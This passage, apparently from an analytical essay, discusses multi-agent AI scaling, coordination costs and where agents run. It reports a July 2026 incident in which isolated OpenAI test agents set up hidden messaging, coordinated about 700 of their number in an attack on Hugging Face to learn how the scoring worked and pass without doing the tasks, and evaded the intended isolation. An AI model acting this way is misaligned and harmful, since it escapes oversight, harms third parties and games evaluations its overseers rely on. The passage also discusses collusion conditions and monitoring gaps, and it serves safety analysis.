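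Communication grew faster than the groups did. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while the groups averaged from 11 turns for the independent design to 44 for the hybrid. The researchers fitted a curve to the number of turns T for n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Ten agents working together would need a predicted 157 turns. If they shared a budget of 4,800 tokens, each turn would get about 31 tokens, compared with 667 per turn for an agent working alone. In tests with up to nine agents, an older Google model did best with seven, and centralized groups of a stronger model gained little from having more than five agents.

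The study also suggests that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. If so, groups would help with fewer tasks as single agents keep improving, but the evidence for a fixed threshold is modest. Single agents already succeeded 62.9 percent of the time on office work, yet debating groups still did slightly better. The effect is also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for similarities among tasks from the same set.

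In a test relevant to the patchwork hypothesis, the researchers mixed stronger and weaker models, sometimes from different companies, on the website tasks. Centralized mixed groups did 12.6 percentage points worse than groups made up of the stronger model alone, and mixed groups that debated did only 2 points better. The test covered only 13 combinations, and the models differed mostly in strength. Agents with different tools or private data might complement one another better.

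Later work also found that coordination overhead grows with the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, on web-development tasks, agents used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight, but total token use kept rising as the groups grew. Tokens per agent also don't measure the quality of the finished work.

These experiments provide little evidence about groups of hundreds or thousands of agents. They also measure success for a given budget, while someone with a lot of hardware may care more about time. If ten agents can finish a week's research in a day, a developer racing competitors might accept three times the cost.

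### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another. Some agents, often those given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, found a way to leave messages through a shared internal service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could pass without doing their assigned tasks.

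The agents developed some organization of their own. One became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to this coordinator. The agents also adopted shared signals for stopping or vetoing work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the others useful information. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones none of them could have reached alone.

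This is good evidence that large numbers of copies of trained models can coordinate without being told to, but not that intelligence can arise from simple parts, because each agent could already read, plan and write programs before it found the others. The agents also worked on only one narrow problem, so they do not meet Tomašev and colleagues' test for a patchwork AGI, which requires new abilities across many subjects.

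The incident also can't show whether a group is more efficient than a single agent, because nobody tested one agent with the same total budget. Many of the 1,200 agents may have added little, and people investigated this group because it had done something alarming. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, though they said these agents were often unreliable. Their dataset also missed a small part of the activity.

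Drexler's 2019 report listed conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude, including a small number of participants, similar histories and goals, actions that everyone can observe, and a plan that works even if some refuse to join. The July agents met most of these conditions, but there were over a thousand of them, so small numbers evidently aren't necessary. Drexler recommended using systems with different training and conflicting goals to check one another. The incident didn't test that advice, because the agents were very similar. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that took part in the investigation, the GPT-5.6 Sol model accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Much of the rest presumably came from a more persistent model that OpenAI used internally.

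### Where agents run and who controls them

The 1,200 agents were distributed only as software. Their hardware was centralized, and OpenAI decided which models to run and for how long. Activity on the message board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, although the investigators didn't know why so many ended then. A group of agents in a data center can lose most of its members at once if the owner stops their runs.

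Agents can cooperate from different places because they usually exchange text, and a message of 1,000 tokens is only about 4 kilobytes. A machine that helps train a billion-parameter model sends about two million times as much data at every step. If the 70,000 messages and files had averaged 4 kilobytes each, a home connection could have carried all of them in under 40 seconds. The slow links that confine training to data centers therefore don't prevent agents from forming a worldwide network.

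Such agents may still depend on data centers for their models. For example, an assistant like OpenClaw can run on a user's computer but call a large model elsewhere. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Where the AI computation happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's own agents | Data centers | The developer or the owner of the chips |
| Agents on users' computers that call a central model | Data centers | Each user for one agent, the model's provider for all |
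| Agents on users' computers with downloaded models | Users' computers | Each user for one agent |
| Digital Gaia | Embedded processors | Millions of separate owners |

In the second arrangement, a million users may give their million agents quite different goals, but the provider can change all of the agents by updating the model. A flaw in that model would also affect every agent at once. The third arrangement is closer to what Vinge imagined, but its models are still trained centrally. None of the three theories therefore supports the assumption that pooling many devices would produce general ability without central training.

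Running as many agents as Evans and colleagues expect would also require a great deal of hardware. By the earlier estimate, one H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model produces 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 100 billion agents each writing 50 tokens per second would need about 360 million H100s, over 20 times the number probably in operation at the end of 2025. If each agent worked only 1 percent of the time, 3.6 million H100s would be enough, which a single large company could own.

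Agents on users' computers may be harder to monitor than OpenAI's agents were in July. OpenAI had records of those agents' actions and reasoning in one place and could give investigators over a thousand transcripts. When a million people's agents call a central model, the provider receives their requests, but it may not know which agents are working together or what they do between requests. If the agents use models from several companies, each provider sees only part of the exchange.
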